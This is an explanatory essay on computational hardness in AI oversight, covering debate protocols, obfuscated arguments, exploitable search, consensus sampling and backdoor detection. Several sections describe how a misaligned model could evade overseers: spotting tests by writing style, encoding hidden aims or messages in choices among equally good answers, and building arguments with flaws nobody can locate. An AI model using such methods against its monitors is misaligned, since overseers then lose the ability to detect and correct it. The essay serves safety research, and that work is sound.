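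The conjectures also concern typical instances of one exactly specified distribution, and nobody can specify the distribution of ordinary text. Anyone who makes the argument must show that neither the data nor the starting weights make the hidden structure easier to find. Biased inputs, for example, made a large parity learnable.

It is much harder to defend the claim that any signal the overseer misses must lie in the gap. Overseers miss patterns for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing what to look for. Models recognise some tests by their writing style, which is easy to compute. Defending the claim would require showing that every difference between tests and real use is hard to find, because a model needs only one easy difference to tell them apart.

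A signal can also be hard for the overseer to detect but easy for the model if the model has a key. In subliminal learning, the student's starting weights are the key. Some hidden aims need no signal in the inputs, because a model can pursue them by choosing among equally good answers.

Finally, a limit on what training can find does not restrict what a model works out afterwards by reasoning or running code, though a true computational threshold still applies there too.

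A narrower claim survives these objections. If a model without any secret information reliably reads a signal, then that signal is not computationally hard to read, because the model's own computation is a fast algorithm for reading it. An overseer with a copy of the model could in principle use the same computation, but would first have to locate it inside the model.

### When hardness works against the overseer

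An overseer also has to search for hidden structure, and the same conjectures can make that search infeasible. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes a model that behaves well in one situation but would misbehave in a related one. The overseer wants to find an input that brings out the bad behaviour. It is easy to check a candidate by running the model, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000.

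Recognising an input can be much easier than constructing it. Checking that two numbers are the factors of a 617-digit number takes one multiplication, but finding them may be practically impossible. A model could therefore, in principle, recognise and respond to an input that no tester can produce. Irving, Bloom and Korbak accept that constructing a bad input may be harder than knowing that one exists. They think such cases are a small part of the practical problem, and that solving only the others would remove much of the risk. They expect a solution to need access to the model's internal activity, but none of the approaches they listed had worked yet.

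In the comments, one reader objected that enough optimization will find an input that makes almost any model produce almost any output, so a search would always find something bad, even in a model with no hidden aim. Another reader suggested searching only among plausible inputs. The post says that there should be a sensible way to exclude such jailbreaks, but that defining it is subtle.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

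Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. In recursive debate, one debater splits its argument into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle, so the judge checks only a small part of a large argument.

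Debate works only if the honest debater can find the false claim, and knowing that one exists may not be enough to find it. Similarly, a number can be shown to have smaller factors without finding them. If 8,633 were prime, 2 raised to the power 8,632 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,633. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 must have smaller factors. This calculation takes only about 13 squarings, but it doesn't reveal what the factors are.

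A dishonest debater can argue that 8,633 is prime by splitting the possible factors from 2 to 92 into intervals and claiming that none of the intervals contains a factor. One of these claims is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97, and a little trial division finds it. It is still fast to test whether a 617-digit product of two large primes is prime, but no known method finds its factors in a practical time on existing computers. Both debaters can therefore know that the argument contains a false claim, but neither knows which one. If each round splits the range into ten, narrowing it to a single number takes about 308 rounds, and an honest debater who guesses has about a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of picking the false claim every time.

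In the language of planted problems, the flaw is easy to detect and hard to recover.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. They did not think the factoring example itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could point out that a proof of the primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. But they had met the same difficulty in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument whose fatal error was very hard to find.

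Honest arguments in these debates could look similar. Two of them had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to reach the right verdict. If an argument needs 60 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that they are all correct is 55%.

Earlier theory suggested that a judge could use debate to settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, but that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters of limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with their own resources.

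One possible remedy is to test whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) consider letting the honest debater choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of its opponent which interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer, that suggests the opponent couldn't have answered the same question about the original number either.

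The remedy requires questions that look hard but come with a known answer, as planted cliques do. But for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, nobody can produce a typical question together with its answer. A commenter also asked why the copy's ignorance should count against the opponent. The respondent acknowledged that justifying this would require showing that the two questions are similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to formalize this usefully.

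### Betting on the flaw without finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the honest side to locate the flaw. A prover answers the question and splits its argument into claims. An estimator then says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Later rounds split that claim further and check whether the new estimates agree with the old one. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet.

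Suppose a false conclusion rests on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Because it doesn't know which claim is false either, it makes no profit on average.

A dishonest estimator can use the same kind of estimate against an honest prover. Suppose all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, which makes the conclusion appear certain to be false even though each individual estimate is off by only 0.1.

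The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the individual claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. In the example with ten claims, ρ is 10. In another example, the conclusion is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which means an error of 0.25 in each of the 40 estimates, so ρ is 4.

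Stability reduces the number of debates that training needs. With ten claims per round and five rounds, a debater who picks claims at random finds a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after about 4⁵ debates, or roughly 1,000, ignoring constants.

In return, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The amount required in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. For q = 10, this factor alone is about a billion, so the result is useful only when q is small. This requirement is an upper bound, so a practical estimator might need less.

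Nobody knows whether training would find such an estimator. The proof constructs one with a form of gradient descent that uses the true answers at every step, which would take exponential time to compute. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but not how to find it quickly. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of its research agenda, says that exponential time is probably unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time construction would work.

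The original main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the version of July 2026.

If the only honest argument is unstable, the protocol cannot distinguish it from a dishonest one and rejects both. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to distinguish them, so this part of their problem remains. Mathematical proofs are a typical example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims with a computer proof checker and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

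### Evidence that fails together

A majority of 40 studies is convincing only if the studies don't all share the same mistake. If nine independent pieces of evidence each point to the right answer 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. If all nine come from one source, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

AISI treats the independence of evidence as a separate research problem, partly because the first analysis of prover-estimator debate relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable. An AI system might supply many pieces of evidence that appear independent but have a common origin. Human judges add to the problem because they have similar biases that persist over time.

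Testing for independence can be computationally hard too. Pieces of evidence could be related like the bits of a parity, so that an overseer who compared them in pairs would find no connection. Real pieces of evidence are probably related in simpler ways, such as by drawing on the same data set, and an overseer could trace those links without solving a planted problem. AISI asks how to judge independence in fields such as engineering and scientific research, and whether debate itself could settle such questions.

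### Hidden aims in equally good answers

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers tasks with many correct answers, such as writing code or giving research advice. A reward for quality doesn't determine which one a model gives. A misaligned model could therefore keep choosing answers that serve another purpose, even if every answer looks good on its own. A choice among 1,024 equally good answers can carry up to 10 bits of information, so a hundred such choices can carry up to 1,000 bits.

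Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem and want to make the choices random. A standard approach in computer science would be to accept only answers whose hash, a random-looking number computed from the text, begins with k zeros. Finding such an answer takes about 2^k attempts, which is impossible when there are thousands of bits of freedom. Rewarding variety in the text is not enough either, because a model could rename a program's variables and leave the important choices unchanged.

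They propose a game between two models, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob sees the question and secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice answers without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule does not flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If the rule flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that his rule does not flag.

Suppose there are four equally good answers. If Alice always gives the same one, Bob can flag it, offer another and win every time. Bob does best by picking one answer at random and flagging the other three, so Alice does best by answering at random, which wins her a quarter of the games. The game therefore makes her spread her answers evenly if the players have unlimited computing power.

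An even spread is useful only if there are enough good answers. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it that looks about as good, such as the same program without a security flaw. If so, at least half of Alice's answers are good. They suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, to focus the game on meaningful choices. It is an open question whether the game still works when both players have limited computing power.

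One commenter objected that the game could make a good model worse. If Alice always gave harmless answers, Bob could flag harmless answers, which would push her towards harmful ones about half the time. A defender of the game replied that Bob would mostly choose narrower rules unrelated to safety. The defender also argued that the game could stop a model from pursuing the same hidden aim across many answers, since the model would have to spread its choices over many aims, but doubted that the game could keep every backdoor out of code, which matters when a single failure is catastrophic.

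Another comment proposed penalizing a model for departing from what a careful human would write next. The reply was that this could limit the model to human ability and would require a continuing supply of human examples. A third point was about Pfau and Irving's own example, research advice that leaves out an important problem. If people can recognise the omission once someone points it out, then in a direct comparison they should prefer advice that mentions the problem, and ordinary training could correct the model.

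To help settle the matter, Pfau and Irving suggested training a model to write vulnerable code, then checking whether playing the game brings the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal.

### Agreement instead of detection

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that inspecting a model's output can fail completely. Under cryptographic assumptions, a model can hide a message in an image or a text so well that no efficient inspection reveals it. Their method checks whether other models could plausibly have produced the same output, rather than looking for the message.

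Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe, but nobody knows which.

1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the three models would have given this answer.
3. Divide the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer is not accepted, start again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

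If the three probabilities are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the method accepts the answer 95% of the time. If they are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.200, it accepts only 15% of the time, because one model gives the answer a much higher probability than the others do.

The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the two safest models, for any definition of "unsafe". If those models produce a flaw once in a million answers on average and R is 4, the method produces it at most four times in a million. An untrusted model can also influence each answer by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2 bits for R = 3. This limits the hidden use of free choices, although the bits can add up over many answers.

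Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images, while a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such images in 30 trials. It returned no image at all for 37% of the prompts with R = 1, but returned an image for every prompt with R = 4.

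This was an easy test. Both ordinary sources used the same model, so their probabilities matched exactly. The third source stood out because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to all others.

Different safe models may agree much less. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the method fails to answer at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 12% for R = 20. For long texts, the overlap can be exponentially small. The method would then almost never answer unless R were enormous, and an R that large would make the safety guarantee worthless.

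The guarantee also depends on having enough safe models. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in two of the three models to defeat the guarantee. But models with a common origin may share a flaw even without an attacker, and some jailbreaks already work on many models. Consensus sampling therefore requires finding models that don't fail together instead of detecting a hidden message.

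### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

More ambitiously, ARC hopes that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can check. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman's 2025 paper for ARC, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

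The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Consider all inputs that end in n zeros. The surprising property is that none of their outputs ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement, each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output. The chance that none does is about

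$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 10, we would expect 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a hint of polynomial length. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every NP puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP.

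ARC is interested in trained networks, which are surprising in a similar way because they make far fewer errors than random ones. It wants explanations of these networks to help estimate the risk of rare failures, and people would not need to understand the explanations. But the conjecture is only that a hint exists and can be checked quickly. Finding the hint could be as hard as solving a planted problem.

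A record of training might supply the hint. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. Together they form a very short description of the network, but computing the weights from them takes a great deal of computation, so ARC suggests adding longer descriptions that take less time to run.

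There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that in experiments with small circuits, the reason for the property was immediately obvious, but small circuits leave little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) proved that with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting one of those versions would show that the conjecture or the extra assumption is false. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith in explaining networks this way and change direction.

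### Do these worst cases occur in training?

Researchers who favour complexity assumptions want AI safety to have protocols like those of cryptography, with proofs based on clearly stated assumptions. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that such proofs give rigorous grounds for preferring one training method to another, though they don't guarantee that the trained system will behave as intended. In debate, people produced obfuscated arguments about physics without using any cryptography, which supports looking at difficult cases.

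A sceptical view is that the hardest cases need special structure that rarely arises in training. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances that researchers could learn to recognise. The reply was that mild forms are common, but giving the other debater more computing power usually resolves them. Factoring is different because there is no partial progress between knowing nothing and finding a factor. No one has yet shown that such abrupt gaps always come with recognisable structure.

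The experiments on parities and staircases partly support the sceptics. Gradient descent finds a pattern most easily when learning part of it already improves the predictions, whereas cryptographers choose problems where partial guesses don't help. Structure that training has built up gradually may therefore tend to be easier to find than a cryptographic secret, but this has not been proved.

AISI proposes a way to make the disagreement more precise. Most encryption requires large circuits, while a network might be better described as a small circuit that combines the results of simpler heuristics. AISI asks whether backdoors would still be hard to detect in a network that fits this description.

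Until someone answers such questions, it matters what happens if a safety argument's assumption is wrong. When an argument in prover-estimator debate is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but its guarantee against dishonest provers still holds. An overseer who trusts a model on the assumption that it cannot read a signal has no such protection if the model can.
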